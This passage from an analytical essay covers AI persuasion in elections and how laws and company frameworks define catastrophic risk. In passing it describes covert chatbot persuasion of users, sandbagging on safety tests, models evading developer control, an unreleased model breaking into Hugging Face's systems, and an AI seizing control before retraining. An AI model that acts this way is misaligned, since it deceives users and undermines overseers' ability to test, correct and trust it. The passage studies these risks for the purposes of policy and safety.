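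The researchers picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs or money. But after five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive version had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to every version of the service, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. The persuasive version mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations.

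Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end, with some users of the ordinary version, moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If support for a monthly payment of $1,500 is treated as a vote, hidden persuasion changed about 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation changed about 21 in 100. The estimate for hidden persuasion is uncertain enough that its true effect on votes could be zero.

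Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated that hidden persuasion moved the people who received an argument because of it by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A brief remark in a conversation about household bills is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. Users of the persuasive version were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

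A determined company might build a more persuasive chatbot, since Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and Hackenburg's results suggest that special training could help. But opinions about a well-known candidate would probably be harder to change than opinions about basic income. The participants also knew they were in a study, though not exactly what it was testing them for.

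There is little evidence yet on how chatbots affected real votes in 2026, though people clearly used them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that experimented with AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them, but this shows only that campaigns tried the technique. The effect is hard to measure because the ballot is secret and researchers cannot check how a participant voted. A campaign could send AI messages in randomly chosen districts and compare the official results with those elsewhere, but an effect of 0.04 points would be far too small to detect this way.

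### The sceptics' case and three replies

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study misinformation, have argued that fears about generative AI are overblown. They think demand, attention and trust limit the influence of false content more than supply does. People who want stories that flatter their side can already find plenty, so a million more may only compete with the existing ones. Most other people spend little time on political content and are wary of sources they do not know.

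The evidence on covert campaigns mostly supports their argument, because many of these campaigns drew little attention even with AI's help. Velez's experiment also supports it, since even a chatbot that people used every week had few opportunities to persuade them. The argument is weaker when a campaign uses someone else's audience and reputation, as the invented Iranian journalists did when real outlets published their articles.

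Even a small effect can decide a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 6 million. A shift of 0.04 percentage points would have been about 2,400 votes. But bad weather or a confusing ballot paper can also decide an election that close, and a campaign has to reach the right state without knowing in advance how close the result will be. The possibility of a close result is a good reason to take small effects seriously, but it isn't evidence that AI will decide many elections.

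Another reply is that personal chatbots remove the limits on attention and trust. A fake news site has to attract readers, whereas people go to a chatbot with their own questions and often trust its answers. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that about half of American adults use chatbots and that millions turned to them for election information. Some of the chatbots recommended candidates or got facts about voting wrong. A wrong registration deadline could prevent someone from voting without changing their beliefs.

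So far, political conversations are a small part of what people do with chatbots. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that about half a percent of American conversations with Claude were about politics, and that only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. Political use rose by about 20% in states with primary elections in May. But as a reader of Free Systems pointed out, these shares of conversations do not show how many users ask about politics. If one user in five asks a single political question among 200 others, politics will be only about 0.1% of conversations.

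Velez's result allows a rough estimate of what a company could achieve by altering a widely used chatbot. If half of all voters used it and the effect on them were 1 point, the total would move by 0.5 points, more than ten times the shift in the starting example above. The estimate is very uncertain, and somebody would probably notice a bias in so many conversations. Still, the sceptics' argument about reach applies much less to a company whose product voters already use than to an outsider trying to find an audience.

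The last reply is that fakes that persuade nobody could still make people doubt genuine recordings, and a politician caught on tape could dismiss the tape as AI-generated. Because most news is true, general suspicion mostly makes people reject true stories. If someone sees 95 true stories and five false ones, and growing suspicion makes them reject an extra 10% of each group, they will reject an average of 9.5 more true stories and 0.5 more false ones.

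None of the persuasion experiments described here measured loss of trust, so their results are not evidence for or against it. Such a loss would also be difficult to attribute to AI, because people have other reasons to distrust politicians and the press. Exaggerated warnings about fakes could have the same effect as the fakes if they lead people to doubt everything they see.

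## What counts as catastrophic, and where manipulation falls

A chatbot that changes a few thousand votes might change who governs a country without killing anyone. Laws and company policies mostly define catastrophic AI risk by deaths and financial losses, so manipulation doesn't fit them well. How a harm is classified can affect how a company responds to it. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on severe risks. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's response, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), included pausing some training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. The framework has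 no level for persuasion that could prompt a similar pause, because OpenAI had removed persuasion from it 16 months earlier.

### Thresholds in law, company policy and philosophy

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from 18 days earlier, sets out the definition. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

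- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information already available elsewhere in a similar form, as well as falls in the value of shares. A fake image like the 2023 one of an explosion at the Pentagon could therefore wipe $100 billion off the stock market without causing any damage the law counts. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), contrasts catastrophic risk with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

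SB 53 mainly requires openness. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the law does not prescribe how safe a model must be. They have no duty under SB 53 to discuss harms outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk in the framework, though such harms may still be illegal under other laws, such as those against fraud.

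OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold, "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If the lowest figures that fit this definition are 2,000 people and $200 billion, the threshold is about 40 times California's for people and 200 times for money. OpenAI says it wants the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

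Both sets of numbers are arbitrary. An earlier draft of SB 53, which the Assembly committee also analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. California's figures also imply that one death or serious injury is equivalent to $20 million in damage, while OpenAI's lowest figures imply about $100 million.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of deaths. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the businesses and products that depend on a model.

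The philosophical idea of existential risk concerns the whole future. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the term, applies it to outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, similarly writes of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a permanent dystopia. Neither definition requires anyone to die, so a worldwide tyranny kept in power permanently by its propaganda would qualify, although SB 53 might not count it.

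| Definition | Harm to people | Money | Single incident? | Limits on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property | Required | Help with weapons, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, evading control |
| OpenAI: severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not mentioned | None in the definition, but five further tests |
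| EU AI Act: systemic risk | No number | No number | Not mentioned | Capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Bostrom and Ord: existential risk | Extinction or permanent loss of potential | None | Not mentioned | None |

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's framework applies to what a model can do, so it has to decide which abilities to watch before anyone has been hurt. It calls the most closely watched ones Tracked Categories. OpenAI measures these abilities before releasing a model and prepares safeguards for when the model becomes too capable. To become a Tracked Category, an ability must create a risk that is:

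1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** a plausible scenario involves harm on the scale of the definition above.
4. **Net new:** nobody could produce the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with the same kind of attacker.
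5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the severe harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Biological weapons show how the tests work together. A model could help someone with basic training make a known pathogen, which gives a causal path to harm. OpenAI can question the model about five stages of making such a weapon, from idea to release. An especially dangerous new pathogen could kill millions, and a novice could not have made one in 2021. OpenAI also sees few ways for society to protect itself once such a weapon exists.

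An old harm passes the "net new" test if AI makes it possible at a much lower cost, so covert propaganda might well pass. The last test is harder for slow harms to pass. Suppose false claims about medicine killed 5,000 people over two years, and health officials could have stopped the campaign after two months. The deaths would be irreversible, but on the most natural reading the outcome as a whole would be neither instantaneous nor beyond remedy, so the ability to produce such claims would fail the test even though the number of deaths was high enough.

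An ability does not have to harm people directly for OpenAI to track it. The company tracks AI self-improvement, a model's capacity to speed up AI research, because it could make new dangers appear faster than the company could identify them. So persuasion's tendency to do harm through other people's decisions is not enough reason to exclude it.

### Three invented cases

Three cases show how the definitions differ:

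- **A fake recording.** Two days before an election for mayor, someone uses a model to fake a recording of a candidate planning to close the town's hospital. She loses by 300 votes and would otherwise have won.
- **False health claims.** For a year, several groups use models to write thousands of posts claiming that a special diet can replace insulin. In towns across the country, 200 people die after stopping their treatment.
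- **A pathogen release.** A man with basic training in biology gets expert-level help from a model, makes a known virus and releases it at an airport. Over the next six months, 4,000 people die.

| Definition | Fake recording | False health claims | Pathogen release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's severe harm | No | No, too few deaths | Yes |
| OpenAI's five tests | No | Probably not | Yes |
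| EU systemic risk | Not as a single event | Arguable | Yes |
| Existential risk | No | No | No |

The fake recording does not meet the first two definitions because it causes no deaths and destroys no property. It still would not meet them if the new mayor cancelled a hospital worth more than $1 billion, since faking a recording for a human client is not among the acts that SB 53 lists. One local election is too small to have a significant effect on the EU market or on society as a whole. But the EU's definition concerns the model, so a regulator could ask whether the same method would work in hundreds of elections.

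The health claims cause four times as many deaths as SB 53 requires, but they involve none of the acts the law lists. They fall well short of OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths. With 25 times as many deaths they would reach that threshold, but the campaign could still be stopped, which would be a problem under the last of the five tests.

The EU's answer is harder to predict. The AI Act protects public health, and posts can spread widely, but the risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Weiss produced convincing fake comments in 2019 with the smallest version of GPT-2, so an older model might have been able to write the posts about diet. A regulator would also need evidence that the posts caused the deaths and that patients had not stopped treatment for other reasons, such as the price of insulin.

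Only the pathogen release meets both SB 53's definition and OpenAI's. If it had killed 60 people, it would have met only SB 53's, although OpenAI would still track the model's ability to give this kind of help because it could kill thousands. If the model had only repeated textbook information, the developer might have a defence in California, because SB 53 excludes information available elsewhere. The release would not be an existential catastrophe, since humanity's long-term prospects would survive it.

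### The words "single incident"

SB 53 leaves out the health claims because they involve none of the acts the law lists. Deleting the words "single incident" to cover gradual deaths would therefore not bring them in. Persuading patients to stop taking insulin is not help with a weapon, and it is not an unsupervised crime if people plan the campaign and approve the posts. If one generated video led 60 people to drink poison in a weekend, that would meet the law's casualty threshold and probably count as a single incident, but it would still not involve a listed act.

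The phrase "single incident" matters more for fraud. SB 53 lists theft by false pretences when a model commits it without meaningful human supervision. If somebody left an AI agent running and it tricked 200,000 people into sending it $10,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, twice the threshold. The risk of this would be catastrophic if the whole campaign counted as one incident, but if each theft were a separate incident, the largest loss would be only $10,000. The committee's analysis gives no rule for counting incidents. Americans lost an estimated $68 billion to scams in 2025, which is 68 times the threshold, but across a great many separate frauds.

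The pathogen case shows that a single incident can cause harm over a long period and in many places. The victims die over six months, wherever the virus has travelled, but a single release connects their deaths. False claims also pass from person to person, and a lawyer could argue that a rumour with one origin is a single incident too. But the 200 deaths in the invented case resulted from thousands of posts written by different groups.

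There are two good reasons to require a common origin. First, a developer can investigate an incident and, as SB 53 requires, report a critical one within 15 days, but it is hard to report a trend with no clear beginning. Second, without the requirement, almost any popular product would eventually reach the threshold. If a chatbot had a billion users and contributed to the death of one in every 15 million, that would be about 67 deaths. This would be terrible for the families, but the rate would not distinguish a catastrophic technology from many ordinary ones.

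Under this approach, nobody has to add up the harm from separate incidents. A company could know that its model had contributed to 200 separate deaths and have no reason to mention them in a framework on catastrophic risk. SB 53 does require developers to report some much smaller events, such as losing control of a model that then injures one person, but it has no similar rule for a death that results from a false belief. A threshold based on single incidents cannot be used to determine whether many small harms can combine into a catastrophe.

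### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a model ability. The Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium risk", so a high persuasion score could have prevented a release. Version 2, published in April 2025, dropped persuasion from the tracked abilities. Fortune reported that experts were divided over the new version as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others raising concerns.

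OpenAI gave several reasons for the change. It already prohibited the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigated influence operations. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that the company restricted the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI also thought that many problems with AI persuasion needed society-wide solutions, and it pointed to its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where content comes from, and its support for state laws on the subject. Finally, it said persuasion risks did not fit the framework's criteria.

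Most of these reasons apply equally to biological weapons. OpenAI bans its users from making them, looks for people who try, and calls in the framework for better public policy and preparation for pandemics. Only the point about the criteria distinguishes persuasion from biological weapons, and OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion fails to meet.

Manipulation probably meets the "net new" criterion, given how much cheaper AI makes the work. Measurement is a more serious obstacle to classing it as catastrophic. Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts an opinion, but experimental scores do not closely track the potential for mass harm. The eight-week test with registered voters showed that the effect can be much smaller in everyday use. It is also hard to trace a path from changed opinions to thousands of deaths. False stories have contributed to mob violence, but usually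 on a much smaller scale. Societies also have remedies for ordinary persuasion, including corrections, rival campaigns and the next election.

OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case for not tracking persuasion alongside biological weapons. Its case for dropping persuasion altogether was weaker, because version 2 introduced Research Categories for abilities that fail the five tests but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in this group, partly because nobody can fully study them without access to classified information. So is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use. Sandbagging hurts nobody by itself, but it could hide a dangerous ability. OpenAI included these despite problems with measurement and indirect harm, so the same problems should not have excluded persuasion.

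The framework still covers one form of persuasion. Its Research Category for long-range autonomy covers models that can carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, including successful "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving away access or information. A model's ability to talk an employee into revealing a password can therefore count under the framework, but there is no separate category for the ability to talk a million people into supporting a coup.

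### Mowshowitz's objection

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument entirely unpersuasive. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the first version, especially because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it, and he objected that it was no longer even a Research Category. He also reported output from o3, one of OpenAI's own models, that described the company's reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot's output can depend heavily on the prompt.

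Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but he did not think this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the old Critical level to show what the company had stopped looking for.

That level matters because the effects of stronger persuasion may not stay reversible. A society relies on journalists, judges, rival politicians and voters who can still change their minds to correct false beliefs. If a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, whoever controlled it could use it on those people too, and they might then defend the false belief instead of correcting it. Voters can normally remove a government that won by deception at the next election, but not if that government can persuade officials to cancel the election and the public to approve. So even if persuasion does not meet OpenAI's last test today, a much more persuasive model could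 change that.

The argument depends on a model being able to convince almost anyone of almost anything, and no model has shown an ability close to that. In the strongest experiments, conversations moved opinions by 10 to 20 points on average, mostly on issues that were not central to people's lives, and part of the effect faded within weeks. People might also use equally persuasive models to argue the other side, though this would not help if one government or company controlled the best ones.

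But the framework exists to prepare for abilities that models do not yet have, and in it OpenAI acknowledges that safeguards may be needed against harms that have never occurred. Mowshowitz's objection gives OpenAI little reason to hold back its current models. It is a better argument for research into warning signs, such as persuasion that works on people who know about it and have good reasons to resist, or whose effects last for months after a single conversation.

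### Google's exploratory threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, kept the threshold but still called it exploratory and open to substantial change. A model reaches the threshold when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" while interacting with people in certain high-stakes situations. It must also be reasonable to expect severe additional harm as a result, compared with a world without generative AI.

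This wording does not require a single incident or give a number for "severe". If patients had stopped taking insulin because of long conversations with a chatbot, the false health claims might qualify, but the framework does not specify whether 200 deaths would be enough. The fake recording would be harder to include, even if it decided a national election, because the voters who heard it had never interacted with the model. Much of the disinformation in known campaigns also reaches people indirectly, through articles, images and posts that a model helped make and someone else distributed.

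Google also recommends how strongly developers should protect each kind of dangerous model against theft. For harmful manipulation it recommends "security level 2+", which includes extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It doesn't recommend a higher level because it expects the harm to happen more slowly and society to be able to defend itself against large-scale misuse. It therefore concludes that the benefits of more expensive security wouldn't justify the lost innovation.

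Google recommends the same level of protection for manipulation as for models that greatly help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the recommendation does not single out manipulation as less serious. Version 3.1 strengthened it for all of these dangers together, and higher levels apply only to models that speed up or automate AI research. Google thus treats the slowness of the harm and society's defences against it as reasons to limit the burden of protection. Under OpenAI's last test, the same considerations could exclude an ability from the Tracked Categories altogether.

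Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might evade human oversight, but so far not manipulation. The omission is odd because the most likely political harms are about that serious. A model that could change the results of several elections without causing large-scale violence might not reach any threshold in the framework. Google has left open the possibility of adding more thresholds.

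### The EU code and OpenAI's second framework

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A developer that follows the code therefore has to consider manipulation even if its own policy treats it as less than catastrophic.

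OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, is the company's response to both the code and SB 53. It uses "systemic risk" as a common name for what the two sets of rules cover. Its definition includes California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also includes the four risks named in the European rules, so influence operations and election interference are back on one of OpenAI's official lists. However, an influence operation would rarely reach the California thresholds, which are the only numbers in the definition.

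The document defines tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for three of the risks. In biology, for example, tier 1 covers a model that offers little more than a search engine, while tier 3 includes one that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. Harmful manipulation has a heading but no tiers. OpenAI explains that its approach is still at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

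Monitoring is a sensible way to detect influence operations. One political comment written by ChatGPT looks much like another, and the evidence of an operation often lies in what an account does over several weeks. A test before release would miss much of this. But monitoring works only on a company's own service and begins after the model is released, so it would be a poor substitute for testing if the worry were that the model itself had become extraordinarily persuasive.

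The early stage of the research is a less convincing reason, because OpenAI published its tiers for loss of control even though it describes most of them as exploratory too. The company says it reviews the tiers for each risk when deciding whether the danger that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It has no tiers for manipulation, so the document identifies no level of persuasive ability that would require stronger safeguards or delay a release. Google's threshold is vague, but its staff can at least check each new model against it.

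These documents are likely to change again. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but this duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which the company describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI was still using the 2025 version on 1 September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. No replacement appears to have followed by early December. The changes OpenAI outlined in August concern monitoring, alignment and computer security, and the company did not mention persuasion in its announcement.

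## The argument for treating the two as separate problems

California's SB 53 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both set mass death and enormous financial loss apart from propaganda, abuse and everyday falsehood. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. The worst outcomes differ greatly in size and in whether people can reverse them.
2. Trial and error works only where people can survive failures and correct them.
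3. The two kinds of harm have different causes and need different remedies.
4. Rules about content rest on contested values, whereas nearly everyone wants to prevent mass death.

The conclusion is that societal harm and catastrophic risk need separate definitions, duties and institutions.

Even if all four premises are true, the whole conclusion does not necessarily follow. Different remedies are a reason for different duties, but one institution can enforce several duties, as a food regulator does with misleading labels and outbreaks of poisoning. Separate institutions make sense only if a shared one would do part of its work badly. That could happen if daily complaints about offensive content crowded out work on rare disasters, or if a political fight over content damaged the institution's reputation in its other work.

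### Size and reversibility

The difference in scale between the two kinds of harm is hard to dispute. A fake image can ruin someone's life or help start a riot, but an engineered virus could kill millions of people.

Reversibility is a weaker basis for the distinction, because some harms from unwanted output are also irreversible. When someone finds sexual images of herself online, made by AI without her consent, the developer can block such requests and a social network can delete the posts, but strangers may have saved copies, and she may never know who has seen them. A death by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it is also irreversible. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) ask in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* whether injustices perpetuated by present-day algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality.

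The premise holds if it concerns a society's ability to recover rather than a victim's. After a wave of abusive images, legislators can ban the tools, police can prosecute the users and developers can protect other potential victims. A large enough catastrophe would destroy the institutions that do these things. But this version of the premise puts the line between the two kinds of harm much higher than California law does. A virus that killed 4,000 people would far exceed the legal threshold and still leave legislators, police and developers able to respond.

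### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

Alignment research has a precise counterpart to the premise about trial and error. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions. People care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The AI must also be unable to corrupt its own training or seize control before retraining changes its behaviour.

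Suppose a chatbot answers a billion questions a day and gives one bad answer per million, or 1,000 a day. If each bad answer costs somebody $10, the daily loss is $10,000, and the total is about $300,000 if the developer retrains the model after a month. That loss is tolerable for a product with so many users, and the developer can use the failures as training data.

Now suppose that one in a million of the bad answers enables someone to start an epidemic. The chance on any given day is only 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one epidemic within 1,000 days, or less than three years, is

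1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

The chatbot's average answer would be as good on the day of the epidemic as on any other day. The developer would need to prevent the epidemic in advance, because retraining the chatbot afterward could only help prevent another one.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the delay before retraining takes effect, measured in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, below a limit that grows in proportion to

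ρ × k × √T

A hundred times as many decisions raise this limit on total loss only tenfold, so the most it allows per decision, on average, falls to a tenth. The limit is meaningful only if ρ × k, the damage AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision could destroy everything, ρ would equal the total value at stake, and a system could lose all of it without exceeding the limit. Such limits can be proved for some simple training problems but not for neural networks. Christiano expected neural networks to behave similarly and was willing to change his mind if experiments showed otherwise.

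Trial and error works only if somebody notices the errors. A user may complain about a bad recipe, but a reader who trusts an invented journalist has no reason to complain. Christiano accepted that a world of low-stakes decisions could still be very dangerous, because it might deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people did not understand. This is a form of accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it suffers a catastrophe.

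Retraining also works only if the developer can apply it to the model causing the harm. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, point out that a developer cannot undo the release of a model that anyone can download. The Russian network CopyCop ran its own copies of Llama, so Meta could not correct them. The same propaganda may therefore be easier to correct when it comes from a company's own service than from a downloaded model.

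Christiano made the distinction so he could start with a part of the alignment problem that researchers could define clearly, not to divide the work between institutions. He contrasted this part with "handling catastrophes", which he did not yet know how to formulate. He expected progress on the first part to help with the second, since both probably require a way to find out what a model knows. His argument is a good reason to demand more testing before release when a single failure could be disastrous, but it gives no reason to assign the work to different people.

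### Causes and remedies

Faking a politician's voice takes a recording and suitable software, while starting an epidemic takes materials and laboratory skill. An AI system could also escape human control without anyone wanting it to. The remedies differ too, since a social network can delete a fake recording, which is not possible with a virus.

On the other hand, the same companies make the models involved in all these cases and use many of the same safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" with three stages at which someone can intervene:

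- Before the misuse, a developer can restrict dangerous abilities, for example by preventing an image generator from making sexual images.
- Once someone has misused the model, others can limit the harm, for example by stopping the images from spreading on social media.
- Afterwards, courts can punish the offender and victims can receive remedies.

Anderljung and Hazell's main example is pornographic deepfakes, but their scheme covers misuse in general, including biological weapons. Early restrictions also tend to block legitimate uses. A model blocked from writing anything about violence, for instance, cannot help someone analyse a war novel. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer to act at the later stages where possible. They consider early restrictions most justified when the potential harm is especially great, when later measures work poorly, or when a restriction can be narrow enough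 to spare most legitimate users.

This approach keeps both kinds of misuse in one framework and uses the severity of the harm to decide where to intervene. It also exposes a problem with the premise that different causes require different institutions. Fraud and biological weapons attacks both begin with a person who wants to do harm, whereas loss of control does not. Grouped by cause, biological weapons belong with fraud. On that premise, catastrophic risk would itself need several institutions. The premise is a better argument for matching each duty to a particular danger than for dividing the dangers into two groups.

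### Contested values

People disagree about whether a chatbot should write erotica or criticise a religion. Christiano argued, in separating alignment from the choice of content, that companies can make different choices and customers can pick between them. Hardly anyone would want companies to differ on whether their chatbots help people start epidemics.

People who agree that mass death is bad can still disagree about a lot. For example, California's threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, and no scientific finding could show which is right. Governments also have to decide how much useful research to give up for a small reduction in risk. Prunkl and Whittlestone identify moral disagreements behind such choices, including whether people have a special duty to those alive today and whether the worst-off should come first. Someone who puts the worst-off first may choose to work on social justice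 even if they accept that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Specialists do not agree on priorities either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, but disinformation and influence was close behind at 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most popular choice got only about twice that.

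Some content rules are hardly contested. Few people defend using AI to make sexual images of children, for example. The premise that people disagree about content rules is most convincing for content that divides political parties, where a new government may reverse the previous one's policy. Britain and the United States have both changed their policies in this area since the start of 2025.

### The renaming of the UK institute

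Britain's AI Safety Institute began in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted it to explore everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, to give policymakers scientific evidence about them.

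Ten days later, Kyle (2025) argued in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He also pointed to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security. His department would deal with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. Kyle's written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), presented the new name as a better description of what the team had always done.

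Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government might leave a range of harms unaddressed after promising to tackle them through its own AI institute. He was unsure whether anyone else would take over the work. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology.

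Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the AI Safety Institute's rebrand a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He argued that security and transparency support each other, and that if the government ignored what data companies use to train models, it would leave that decision to the most powerful internet platforms. The department replied that bias and freedom of speech had never been priorities for the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*.

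That reply is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, although an institute can have a subject in its remit without giving it priority. In his letter, Kyle answered part of Birtwistle's complaint by naming other places for work on bias. But funding ways to reduce discrimination is different from testing the leading models for it, and the letter did not assign that testing to anyone.

The new remit mainly separates crime and security from politically contested content, rather than societal harm from catastrophe. It includes fraud and child sexual abuse alongside chemical and biological weapons, and the institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. It is unclear whether the remit covers disinformation. The announcement did not name it among the excluded subjects, and Kyle promised to protect citizens from people who would use AI against democratic values and institutions,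 which could well describe a foreign influence operation.

### Misinformation and "woke AI" in US policy

In July 2025, the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guidance on managing AI risks. The plan justified this by saying that federal policy should not interfere with freedom of speech.

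On the day the plan came out, President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. "Woke AI" is a disparaging term for AI that promotes left-wing views on topics like race and gender. The order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and be politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, which matches the complaints about Gemini. The order applies only to government purchases and advises restraint in regulating models sold to everyone else.

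*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to put these principles into their purchasing rules. Sellers must provide basic documents about a model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can ask for more, such as results from tests that compare how a model answers paired political questions. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires after two years unless the government extends it.

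Hickok (2026) says in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that enforcement has been uneven. Sellers largely evaluate their own models, and agencies have to change existing contracts only where practicable. Her main example is Grok, which remained in wide federal use despite producing Holocaust-denial talking points and other conspiratorial material. Hickok is a party to the dispute, since her organisation had joined a campaign against the government's use of Grok. But the order's requirement of historical accuracy plainly applies to the Holocaust.

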